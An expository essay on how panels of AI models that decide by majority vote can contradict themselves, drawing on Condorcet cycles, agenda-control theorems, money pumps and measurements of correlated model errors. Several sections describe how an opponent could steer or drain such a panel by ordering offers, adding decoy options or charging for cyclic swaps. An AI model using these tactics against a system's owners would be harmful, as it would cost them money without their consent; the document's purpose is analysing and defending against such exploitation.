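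The square-root case arises only when the conclusion depends on a single premise. For a decision like the settlement, contradictions either quickly become rare as the panel grows or persist, depending on how often members accept both conditions. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, each member has a 64% or 70% chance of accepting both, and the other three consistent combinations split the rest equally. The probability of a contradiction then falls exponentially with panel size. In another example, some or all members may have a 4% chance of rejecting both conditions and a 32% chance of holding each of the other three combinations. Most such members accept p and most accept q, but only about a third accept both, so contradictions persist however large the panel is.

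Even in the favourable example, the long-run result offers little assurance for small panels. If each member independently accepts both conditions with 64% probability, the chance of a contradiction rises from about 5.5% with three members to 11% with nine. It falls to about 0.2% with 101 members, but few builders run panels that large.

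## When do majority preferences form a cycle, and what can be gained by setting the order of votes?

Suppose the supplier drafts three settlements, x, y and z, and the three models' rankings form Condorcet's cycle again. A ranks them x, y, z, B ranks them z, x, y, and C ranks them y, z, x. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Whichever settlement the system accepts, two of its three models prefer the same alternative to it.

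Groups often deal with several options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the next. The order in which the options come up is the *voting agenda*, and here it decides the outcome:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y beats z | x beats y | x |
| z beats x | y beats z | y |
| x beats y | z beats x | z |

Anyone who controls the agenda can get the settlement they want by holding it back until the last vote. They don't have to persuade or deceive any of the models, which all vote for what they prefer.

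The chair usually controls the agenda in a committee, and the builder's code may control it in a composite system. But if the system compares each new offer from the supplier with the best one so far, the supplier controls the agenda by choosing which offer to send next.

### Ending with an option that everyone thinks worse

In the three-way cycle, the result is always at least one model's first choice. With four options, the result can be worse than that. Suppose the supplier now has these settlements to offer:

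- w: the two companies share the warehouse.
- x: the supplier keeps the warehouse and pays compensation.
- y: the company keeps the warehouse and pays €100,000.
- z: the company keeps the warehouse and pays €120,000.

A ranks them x, y, z, w. B ranks them w, x, y, z, and C ranks them y, z, w, x. All three prefer y to z, since z is the same deal at a higher price. The supplier starts with y on the table and then makes its other offers one at a time:

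| Vote | Votes for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y against x | A and B | x |
| x against w | B and C | w |
| w against z | A and C | z |

The company pays €120,000 for something it could have bought for €100,000. No model's preferences changed, and every model would have voted for y over z, but the agenda never included a vote between the two.

The supplier needs w for this to work, even though w isn't the final choice. Without w, x beats both y and z, and there is no cycle. So an opponent who can add options may be able to create a cycle where the original options had none.

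### McKelvey's theorem

Both examples depend on carefully chosen rankings. But McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that cycles are normal when a decision has several dimensions, such as price and duration, and that a series of majority votes can then lead to almost any option. His model treats each option as a point in space, with one dimension for each issue. Each member has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it.

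McKelvey's theorem mainly assumes that no option beats every other in a majority vote and that members vote sincerely, meaning that in each vote they choose whichever of the two options they prefer and ignore the votes still to come. Under these assumptions, for any two points, some agenda leads from the first to the second.

For example, three models might vote on changes to a lease's length and its number of storage rooms. A's ideal is the current lease, B's adds ten months, and C's adds ten storage rooms. Each model prefers the offer closest to its ideal, with one month counting the same as one room.

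| Offer | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Prefer it to the previous offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 more months, 3 more rooms | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | (starting point) |
| 6 more months, 6 more rooms | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | B and C |
| 6 more months, 5 fewer rooms | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | A and B |
| 5 fewer months, 5 fewer rooms | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | A and C |

After three votes, the system has accepted a lease that is further from every model's ideal than the one it started with. In each vote, a different pair of models gains a little and the third loses, often by much more. A majority vote takes no account of the size of that loss.

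McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result beyond preferences based on simple distance. Under these broader conditions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. The later *The Condorcet set* applies the idea to linked yes-or-no propositions, where the order of the questions can also affect the answers.

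The assumption that no option beats all the others nearly always holds with two or more dimensions. An unbeaten option requires the members' ideal points to balance around it in a very particular way. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) describes this as highly unlikely in large elections. With three members, one ideal point would have to lie exactly on the straight line between the other two for an unbeaten option to exist.

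The theorem shows only that a suitable agenda exists, and somebody still has to find and keep control of it. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that moving a group towards the centre of its members' views is much easier than moving it away. In the lease example, it takes three votes to reach the bad lease but only one to return, because all three models prefer the starting point. Anyone else who can make a proposal could therefore undo the damage, but an opponent who is the only source of offers doesn't face this risk.

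### Steering a real club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on their own large flying club, which had to decide which aircraft to buy. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), they recall that early discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly and were to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one to lead to the kind of fleet they wanted, and the club chose that kind of fleet.

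One meeting is weak evidence, since the club might have chosen that fleet anyway, so the researchers then ran laboratory experiments. They paid volunteers according to the option their group chose and used agendas designed to produce particular outcomes. They concluded that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough to control the decision. They didn't yet know how wide a range of cases this covered, or exactly why the method worked.

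Under their agendas, people chose between groups of options, then narrowed down the winning group. This kind of agenda can change the outcome even when there is no cycle. Suppose the company can buy no insurance, basic insurance or full insurance. Model A prefers them in that order, B in the reverse order, and C ranks basic first, none second and full last. Basic beats each alternative two to one. But suppose the models first vote on whether to buy basic insurance or do something else. If each model votes for the side that contains its favourite, A and B choose "something else". In the next vote, A and C choose no insurance over full insurance.

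*Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro, 2026) studies a similar method, in which an organiser splits the options into two groups, voters pick a winner from each, and the two winners meet in a final. The voters' rankings all follow the same circular order but start at random places in it. With 51 voters and 30 options, there was a better than 91% chance that the organiser could make any of the 30 win by choosing the split, without seeing any rankings. De Santis and colleagues had earlier found that in a knockout tournament, nine voters with the right rankings are enough to let an organiser make any of eight options win. They stress that such rankings are an extreme case, not a realistic picture of voters. Still, the draw may matter as much as the answers, which should be a concern for builders who use a knockout to choose between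 many candidate answers.

### When the options lie on a line

Cycles can't arise if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged on a line so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of such members, the middle member's favourite beats every other option (Miller, 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*). This is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

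The three-way cycle breaks this rule. If three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But in the cycle, A ranks z last, B ranks y last and C ranks x last, so none of the three can be in the middle.

When only the price is at issue, then, majority voting on pairs of offers is probably safe. If three models think the right payment is €90,000, €100,000 and €130,000, the €100,000 offer beats any other. The protection disappears once the supplier can also vary something else, such as who gets the warehouse.

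### Members who look ahead

McKelvey's voters do not consider later votes. Suppose instead that the three models know the supplier will put y against x, then the winner against w, then the winner against z. They can predict that z would beat w in the last vote, so choosing w in the second vote would lead to z. A and B both prefer x to z, so they choose x over w in the second vote, even though w is B's favourite, and x then beats z.

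The supplier can still gain something from a fixed agenda. If it puts up w first and x second, the models know that if they keep y, x will beat it in the second vote. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between w and x, and w wins. But no fixed agenda that starts at y can end at z. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when voters look ahead, the agenda can't lead to an option that the starting option *covers*. Here y covers z because a majority prefers y to z and anything that beats y also beats z.

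This result, which until recently seemed to show that experienced voters could keep an agenda setter in check, assumes that the setter announces the whole list in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) instead models a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. It illustrates the difference with the same pattern of rankings as the four settlements above.

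Suppose the supplier likes z best, then w, then x, then y. In each round it proposes whatever it likes best among the options that would beat the current one. The models know this and vote with the final outcome in mind. The table shows where they end up:

| Current settlement | One proposal left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | x | w | z |
| x | w | z | z |
| w | z | z | z |
| z | z | z | z |

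With three proposals left and y on the table, the supplier proposes x. The models will end at z if they accept x and at w if they refuse. A and C prefer z to w, so they vote for x, and the company again pays €120,000 for the €100,000 deal.

All three models would rather keep y and can foresee the outcome, but they can't prevent it because they can't commit to how they will vote later. If y survived until the last round, A and B would vote for x instead, and the models take this into account in every earlier vote.

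Ali and colleagues prove that the setter always gets its favourite, given enough rounds, if and only if for every other option there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Adding side payments to a negotiation is enough to meet this condition, and under simple majority rule the setter then needs only three rounds. A system that negotiates over money is therefore vulnerable to control by the setter.

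The result holds only if there is a deadline, since other researchers have found that the setter is restrained when a decision can be reopened indefinitely. And the result about side payments doesn't apply if any member has a veto. If the system required unanimity to give up an offer already on the table, C would block the move from y to x, but one stubborn or faulty model could also block a good offer.

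An older paper, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), had already questioned whether looking ahead protects voters much. Most theorists had studied agendas in which the winner of one vote faces the next proposal. The paper considers the other kinds that legislatures use, and finds that the agenda has more influence on the outcome under these, even when everyone votes strategically.

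### Rules about what can come to a vote

Most legislatures restrict what members can propose and when. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) answered McKelvey by considering votes on one dimension at a time. In the lease example, A and C oppose extra months and A and B oppose extra rooms, so no proposal to change a single term can pass, and the lease stays as it is.

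This works only if the rules require a separate vote on each issue. B and C would both accept a package of four more months and four more rooms, because each gains more from the term it favors than it loses from the other. Commercial offers usually come as packages, so a system that votes on one term at a time may have to reject or split up many of the offers it receives.

Rules also give power to whoever applies them. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) attributes the influence of committees in the US Congress partly to their ability to block a bill late in the process. A fixed procedure may stop outcomes from cycling, but the group will often settle on something that suits whoever decides last.

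### How common are cycles among people?

The political scientist William Riker argued that cycles and manipulation had shaped major decisions in American history. One of his examples was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in territory gained from Mexico. In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie replies that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record, and that a corrected reading shows no cycle. Mackie attributes the related spending bill's initial failure to "mischiefs and blunders". In another chapter, *Other cycles debunked* (Mackie, 2009), he examines the remaining published claims of cycles he could find.

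Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker, and sees no solid evidence that deliberation has the benefits claimed for it. Historical cases are hard to settle because a roll call records only how members voted on the proposals before them. To establish a cycle, a historian usually has to infer how members would have voted between two proposals that were never put against each other.

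Surveys that record fuller preferences avoid some of this guesswork. Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, turning people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. In the 212 parliamentary elections, they found no cycle that left an election without an overall winner. In the 41 presidential elections they found one, in Peru in 2011, and it disappeared when they corrected for voter groups the survey had under-represented.

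Their explanation is that voters' preferences are roughly single-peaked. People tend to rate a party lower the further it is from their own position on a left-right scale, and a centre party gets fewer last-place rankings than the parties on either side of it. This is enough to prevent cycles even though some voters don't fit the pattern.

Votes on ranked ballots give similar results. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other head-to-head. There was none in two of 538 US elections and 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, while all 328 Australian elections had one. One of the two US cases was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, which *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) examines. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

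Small groups are more likely to have no Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, most of them far smaller than a public election, and about 26% had no Condorcet winner. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling site, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least ten votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300. Some of the polls without a winner probably had ties rather than cycles, since ties are more common when few people vote. But these polls resemble a panel of models more closely than a national election does, because they have few voters and their options may not fall on a left-right scale.

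If three members rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, or 5.6%. With four options, the chance that none beats all the others is one in nine. So even a panel with no structure in its preferences would usually have a clear winner. But an opponent who can choose which options to add isn't limited to random profiles, and needs to find only one cycle.

### Which of these protections does a panel of models have?

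The forum post *Agenda manipulation* suggests that these results may apply better to machines' preferences than to people's. This seems right about sincere voting in many current designs. A member that is asked to pick the better of two offers doesn't know which offer comes next, so it can't take later votes into account. A builder could tell the members about the rest of the negotiation and ask them to think ahead. But when the opponent decides on its offers during the negotiation, the members are in the situation that Ali and colleagues describe, and even perfect foresight may not protect them.

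Whether a panel's preferences are single-peaked depends more on the question than on the models. A panel that judges only a price, or how cautious to be, may well have single-peaked preferences. Models trained on similar data may also rank complicated packages in similar ways, which would make cycles rarer, but this has to be measured. Evidence that cycles are rare in elections doesn't settle the question, because it comes from large electorates choosing among parties on a familiar political scale.

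A panel could be better protected than a committee because its builder can write the voting procedure into the code, where members can't forget it and a chair can't bend it. The system could set its own deadline, collect all the offers before then, and ask each model for a full ranking before deciding. The order in which the offers arrived would no longer matter, provided it didn't influence the models' rankings. However, the supplier could still add an option like w, and the system would still need a rule for choosing when the rankings form a cycle.

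If the system has to answer offers as they come, it can still keep a record of them. At a human meeting, someone would probably point out that z is just y with €20,000 added. Models that see only the latest pair of offers can't detect this unless the system shows them the earlier ones. Before accepting z, the system could compare it with every offer already turned down, and would find that all three models prefer y. This helps only if the supplier will still agree to y, so the check should come before the system gives y up.

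## How can an opponent profit from an inconsistent position?

An agenda setter profits from a majority cycle by steering the system to the settlement the setter wants. A supplier that doesn't care which settlement the company holds can also profit by charging a fee for every change.

### A money pump against three models

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts, one by one, until it is back where it began but with less than it had. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The dean repeatedly offers to swap his current contract for one he prefers, for $20 each time. After three swaps, the professor has his original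 contract and is $60 poorer.

A panel can behave like the professor even though none of its models has circular preferences. Take the settlements x, y and z again, with A ranking them x, y, z, B ranking them z, x, y, and C ranking them y, z, x. Suppose each model thinks its first choice is worth €120,000 to the company, its second €110,000 and its last €100,000. The company holds x, and the supplier charges €1,000 per swap. The table shows what each model thinks the company gains or loses, counting the fee:

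| Swap | Model A | Model B | Model C | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x for z | −€21,000 | +€9,000 | +€9,000 | B and C |
| z for y | +€9,000 | −€21,000 | +€9,000 | A and C |
| y for x | +€9,000 | +€9,000 | −€21,000 | A and B |

The company ends with x and has paid €3,000. The round is also a €3,000 loss by each of the three models' own figures. The supplier can start again at once, because the rankings haven't changed.

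A swap passes if two models each rate the new settlement above the old one by more than the fee. Here each model that votes yes rates the new settlement €10,000 higher before the fee, so the supplier could charge almost €10,000 per swap and almost €30,000 per round. If B rated x only €500 above z, the supplier would have to charge less than €500 for the first swap. The supplier must also be able to deliver all three settlements, and it takes a risk if the panel might stop partway through a round.

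### Does the panel have to be short-sighted?

The professor and the panel both judge each offer as if no other would follow. Suppose instead that the models know the whole series of offers in advance and that a refusal ends it. They can see that the panel would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead back to x with three fees paid. B and C prefer z with one fee paid, so the panel refuses the second swap. The company has then made an ordinary purchase, paying €1,000 for a settlement that a majority prefers to x.

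Many philosophers once thought that foresight protects an agent with circular preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump that works even against an agent with foresight, because the exploiter keeps offering trades after the agent refuses. The argument relies on backward induction, which means predicting the last choice and reasoning back to the first. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this method assumes too much, because it requires agents to expect themselves to choose rationally even after they have chosen irrationally.

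The Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids that assumption. Applied to the panel, which again starts with x, it consists of three offers that the supplier announces in advance:

1. The company pays €1,000 to keep x, and the negotiation ends.
2. If it refuses, it can swap x for y at no charge, and the negotiation ends.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap x for z at no charge.

If the third offer came up, B and C would vote for z. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting z, and since A and C prefer y to z, they would accept y. Refusing the first offer then means getting y. A and B prefer x to y even at a cost of €1,000, so the panel pays. It could have kept x without paying by refusing all three offers, and all three models would have preferred that. At each offer, the models predict a choice that would end the negotiation, so their reasoning never depends on what they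 would do after a mistake.

This is compatible with Shepsle and Weingast's result that a fixed agenda can't lead forward-looking voters to an option that the starting option covers. Their result concerns agendas in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal, whereas here accepting an offer ends the series.

A short-sighted panel would do better against these three offers. It would refuse to pay for a settlement it already has, refuse y, and take z for free. So to choose a pump, an opponent needs to know whether the panel looks ahead.

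The panel could still be exploited if it refused any step that might lead to an outcome it would never pick from the full list. Gustafsson designed another pump for agents with this policy. Suppose the two sides have agreed to choose x, y or z by lot, with equal chances. The models foresee that, whichever comes up, a majority will pay €2,000 to swap it for the settlement that beats it. Each settlement would be swapped for a different one of the three, so the chances would stay equal and the company would in effect have the same lottery minus €2,000. The supplier now offers to give up the later swap in return for €1,000. Both paths lead to an outcome the panel would never pick from the full list, so its policy can't help, and all three models have reason to pay, even though they could keep the lottery for free by refusing both this offer and the later swap.

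Gustafsson uses these cases to argue that circular preferences are irrational, and doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such an exploiter. He also requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. But a company loses the €3,000 whether or not its system counts as irrational, and a member that sees only the current offer is exposed to the simplest money pump.

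### What if the panel remembers, or prefers to keep what it has?

These arguments assume that a choice depends only on the options still open. By the third swap, the company has already paid two fees, but the panel ignores both the fees and the fact that it once held x. A forum question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, challenges arguments that rely on such unrealistic assumptions.

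Memory helps a panel, but how much depends on how the panel uses it. Suppose the system never pays for a settlement it has held before. It will refuse the third swap, but by then the company will have paid two fees and be left with y, an outcome that A and B both rank below x.

A better rule is to accept an offer only if a majority prefers it, counting all fees, to *every* settlement the company has held. The first swap passes, but the second fails because A and B prefer x at no cost to y at €2,000. The company stops at z after one fee, as it would with foresight, but the models don't have to predict anything. The same rule blocks the Upfront Money Pump, since everyone prefers x for nothing to x for €1,000. However long the series, the company can't end up paying for what it started with. The drawback is that the outcome depends on where the company started, and the company may have to turn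 down an offer that a majority prefers to what it now holds.

Such a rule is harder for a person to stick to. One objection to the Upfront Money Pump is that the professor can't make his future self refuse the later offers, so keeping x for nothing was never an option. Gustafsson replies that he can't because his preferences are circular. A builder can write the refusals into the system's code. The majority preferences would still be circular, so Gustafsson's criticism would still apply to them, but the supplier would get nothing.

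The system could also keep what it has unless a large majority votes to change. Requiring all three votes stops every swap in the table, because each one moves some model from its first choice to its last. A threshold short of unanimity may not be enough for larger panels. With four models and four settlements, every swap in a cycle can win three of the four votes.

A unanimity rule protects the system only if the system keeps what it has when the models disagree. Suppose a chair model may instead decide as it likes then. If the models disagree about swapping x for y, the chair may accept the swap. If they also disagree about paying €1,000 to swap y back for x, it may accept that too, although all three models would rather have kept x and paid nothing. Gustafsson describes a similar money pump for someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. The pump is unreliable, because the exploiter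 can't count on the second trade and may only have exchanged one fruit for the other.

### Choosing which question to ask

An opponent can profit from a discursive dilemma with a single well-chosen question. In the original settlement, the models vote two to one that the supplier has complied (p) and that the company can do without the warehouse (q), but two to one against the deal (r). A supplier that wants the deal therefore asks about p and q, and a law firm that hopes to represent the company in court asks about r.

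Neither the supplier nor the law firm has to know how the models voted. If most of the models accept the deal, most of them must also accept each condition, so the supplier never does worse by asking about the conditions. For the same reason, the law firm never does worse by asking about the deal.

Suppose the deal is worth €80,000 to the supplier, and each of the three models independently has a 60% chance of accepting each condition. In about 12% of cases, both conditions pass but the deal fails, so choosing the question is worth about €10,000 to the supplier on average. This assumes that the company acts on whichever answer it gets, as it might if its purchasing software signs a deal once the system confirms both conditions.

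Unlike a money pump, this tactic doesn't guarantee the company a loss. The deal may be good, and A judges that it is. The tactic is also harder to detect than a money pump, because a system that has answered only about the deal, or only about the conditions, hasn't publicly contradicted itself.

### Quoting the system against itself

If the system has answered all three questions and the supplier quotes its "yes" answers to p and q, the company must either accept the deal or withdraw one of those answers. The supplier's gain depends on how much the company would lose by each choice.

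Suppose B and C think the deal would leave the company €25,000 worse off than going to court. Withdrawing p would mean suing, at a cost of €30,000, to recover a payment that the company made because the supplier had complied. Withdrawing q would mean cancelling a contract with a logistics firm and losing a €40,000 deposit. The cheapest choice is to accept the deal, although two of the three models oppose it. If the deposit were only €10,000, the company would withdraw q, and the supplier would gain nothing from its quotation. So an opponent who plans to use the system's answers later has a reason to get the company to spend money based on them first.

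Other people can use two of the same three verdicts to argue for the opposite of the third. The warehouse's landlord can argue that the company rejected the deal although the supplier complied, so it must need the warehouse and should be willing to pay more rent. A rival supplier can argue that the company rejected the deal although it could do without the warehouse, so its current supplier must have broken the agreement.

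### Can a system be inconsistent without being exploitable?

In each of these cases, the company loses money only because of how it acts on its system's answers. Philosophers have debated a similar point about people whose probabilities don't add up to 100%. Pettigrew's *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) discusses someone who is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 20% confident that it won't.

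The standard view is that a bet is worth its prize multiplied by the person's confidence of winning it. On that view, he should sell a bet that pays £100 if it rains for £65, and a bet that pays £100 if it doesn't for £25. He collects £90 and has to pay out £100 whatever the weather. (A set of bets like this, which loses money whatever happens, is called a Dutch book.)

Brian Hedden argued in 2013 that the seller should refuse the first of these bets. The seller should weight his gain or loss in each outcome by his confidence in that outcome, even if his confidence levels don't add up to 100%. Selling the bet on rain loses him £35 if it rains and gains him £65 if it doesn't. Since 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, he shouldn't sell. By this method, his lowest prices are £75 for the bet on rain and £25 for the other. These add up to £100, so nobody can be sure of a profit by buying both bets from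 him.

Pettigrew accepts that Hedden's method is sometimes the more sensible one. Someone who is 99% confident of a claim and also 99% confident of its negation shouldn't pay £98 for a bet on the claim that pays £100. But Hedden's method has odd results too:

- Two people both have zero confidence that it will stay dry. One is 1% confident of rain and the other 99%. Hedden's method requires both to pay £99 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains.
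- Someone is 60% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain. But his confidence in the two ways it could rain, with wind and without, adds up to only 40%, and for the two ways it could stay dry it adds up to 60%. If he has to bet one way or the other at equal prices, the method favours rain when he considers two possibilities and no rain when he considers four.

Hedden responds to the second case by blaming the person's confidence levels rather than the method. Pettigrew suggests instead that people with incoherent probabilities may follow either method, and that their probabilities are irrational if they even *permit* a guaranteed loss.

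In a composite system, the builder's code determines how answers lead to actions. A system that posts a separate price for each bet uses the standard method, and anyone can trade against its prices. A system that considers all its relevant answers before acting may avoid exploitation, as Hedden's bettor does. The same applies to yes-or-no verdicts. If the company acts only on the vote about the deal, the supplier gains nothing by asking about the conditions, provided nobody has spent money because of those answers. But a chair model may switch between the two methods, so Pettigrew's stricter test seems safer for chair designs. Under that test, the builder checks whether anything the system is permitted to do would lead to a certain loss.

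### When no offer stays accepted

The cycle can also hurt a supplier that isn't trying to exploit it and only wants a lasting agreement. Suppose the company's system may ask to reopen a settlement, and each round of renegotiation costs each side €9,000. Whichever settlement is in force, two models think another is worth €10,000 more, so they vote to reopen. After five rounds, each side has spent €45,000. If going to court would have cost each side €40,000, a supplier that expects five rounds has reason to sue at the start. Both sides would have done better to keep any of the three settlements.

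An enforceable contract largely prevents this, since the supplier can refuse to reopen it. The danger is greater where no court can enforce the agreement, as between states. *Foreign Policy by Coalition*, by Hagan, Everts and colleagues, describes governments in which no single actor or group has the authority to commit the state in international affairs. A composite system's joint verdict, by contrast, can commit the company if the company allows it. But if the system's majorities are cyclical, its next vote may go against the commitment.

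The other side may also struggle to know what to offer. The lecture outline *Domestic Politics and Social Choice* warns that groups can make choices that an outside analyst can't predict. This unpredictability may protect the company from a money pump, because an exploiter has to know which way the cycle runs. But it also makes it harder for an honest supplier to find an offer that will last.

### Can a divided group act like one person?

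Theories of bargaining and war often treat a state as a single rational actor, even though its ministries and agencies disagree. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1988 that a state with bureaucratic politics can still be represented as a unitary rational actor. If the same is true of a panel, an opponent can bargain with the panel as it would with a person, and much of the trouble described above does not arise.

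Whether a group's preferences cycle depends on how the group decides. *Rational Choice Agency and Structure* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) states that a model of an actor maximizing utility has to assume only that the actor's preferences don't cycle. The panel in the money pump violates this assumption, but the same three models would satisfy it if the system added up their valuations and chose the settlement with the highest total. Each settlement totals €330,000, so the system would be indifferent between them and would refuse to pay for any swap. If C valued y at €130,000 instead of €120,000, the system would choose y and keep it.

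More generally, a group that gives each member a fixed weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted total of their valuations behaves like one person with stable preferences. Officials who fight hardest over what matters most to them may come close to this. A majority vote doesn't work this way, because a model that expects a loss of €21,000 has the same say as one that expects a gain of €9,000. So Achen's conclusion may apply better to some ministries than to a panel that votes. But adding up valuations requires the models to use the same scale, and it gives more influence to a model that overstates its figures.

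A voting panel can also behave like one person if its members differ in only one respect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices showed little or no cycling, so a money pump against a single model would probably fail on questions like these. All the models disliked risk, but to different degrees.

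Buchanan and Foster describe each model's attitude with a single number for how much it dislikes risk. If that description is right, the models can be ranked by caution, so the preferences of a panel with an odd number of models won't cycle either, and an opponent is in effect dealing only with the model in the middle of the ranking.

The panel is vulnerable when two investments are almost equally attractive. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. If the middle model is nearly indifferent, an opponent might be able to change the panel's choice just by rearranging the list.

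## How often do panels of AI models contradict themselves?

The theorems show that a panel of consistent models can contradict itself, but not how often a real panel will. The closest evidence for linked judgments comes from simulated voters. *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups* (Kopecky and Betz, 2024) simulated groups of 51 members voting on 20 propositions. Every member was consistent, but the majority verdicts of the most diverse groups were consistent only 29% of the time.

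### Simulated groups with linked propositions

Each run began with a computer-generated set of arguments that linked the 20 propositions. Members had to judge every proposition and couldn't accept an argument's premises while denying its conclusion. There are about a million ways to answer yes or no to 20 propositions, and the arguments left between 16 and 4,096 of them, depending on the run. Each member held one of these permitted sets of judgments, and the researchers checked whether the majority verdicts also formed one.

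They varied the groups in two ways. Diversity is the chance that two members picked at random hold different types of view, after an algorithm has sorted similar views into types. Polarisation is highest when a group splits into two camps that disagree about everything. The table shows how often the majority verdicts were consistent, over more than 21,000 runs:

| Score, from 0 to 1 | Groups by diversity | Groups by polarisation |
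|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

Kopecky and Betz attribute the pattern to large clusters of members who mostly agree. Suppose 26 of the 51 members agree on 15 of the propositions. They outvote the rest on all 15, and since each of them is consistent, those 15 verdicts can all be true together. Any contradiction must involve at least one of the other five propositions. A group with little diversity has one large cluster. A highly polarised group has two, and with an odd number of members the larger one prevails. In a diverse group, members scatter into many small clusters, none of which controls much of the result.

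A cluster can have this effect without agreeing on everything. More than half the members held exactly the same views in only 2% of the diversity runs and 15% of the polarisation runs.

Adding arguments didn't reliably reduce contradictions, and among the most diverse groups it made them more common. Each new argument rules out some sets of judgments, so verdicts that no cluster controls are less likely to form a permitted set by chance. The share of all possible sets that were permitted fell from one in 256 with the fewest arguments to one in 65,536 with the most. A builder who gives every model the same arguments therefore can't assume that the joint verdicts will be consistent, unless the arguments leave little room for disagreement.

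These percentages don't apply to a panel of three or nine AI models. The simulated groups were larger and voted on 20 propositions at once, and a single contradiction counted as a failure. Their members also had no tendency towards the truth, whereas AI models often lean towards the same answer. The mechanism should still apply, though, because two like-minded members can decide every verdict on a panel of three. The risk of contradiction therefore depends on how much the models on a panel differ.

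### How different are the models on a panel?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people.

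The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. To express this as a number of votes, the paper uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of members and φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. Nine members count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), and as one vote if they always err together (φ = 1). The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

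The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other collections of texts, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel can still be more accurate than its average member, which matters to a builder who doesn't know in advance which member is best.

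Smaller models show the same pattern. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible panels of three from the five small models that were best at grading answers. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Groups that debated did worse, each scoring between 0.7 and 3.3 percentage points below its strongest member.

Average correlations can also understate how often every member fails on the same question. In one set of 67 models from 21 providers, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A vote among those models could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the questions.

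Questions of value have no agreed answers, but researchers can still measure how much views on them differ. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, applied a measure used for citizens' assemblies to groups of language models. The models showed about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human assemblies. Discussion brought people's views closer together but moved the models' views further apart. This weakens the hope, which List raised for human groups, that discussion will make members' judgments orderly enough for majority voting to give consistent results.

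A panel of models that share many errors can still split often enough for contradictions to be possible. The nine judges, together worth about two independent votes, were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences. The researchers deliberately included many pairs that divide people, so this result overstates disagreement on ordinary questions.

### Does a more diverse panel contradict itself more?

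To reduce shared errors, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recommends choosing models that reason differently over adding more models of the same kind. The simulation suggests a drawback, because a large cluster of similar members keeps the joint verdicts consistent, and choosing more varied models breaks up that cluster.

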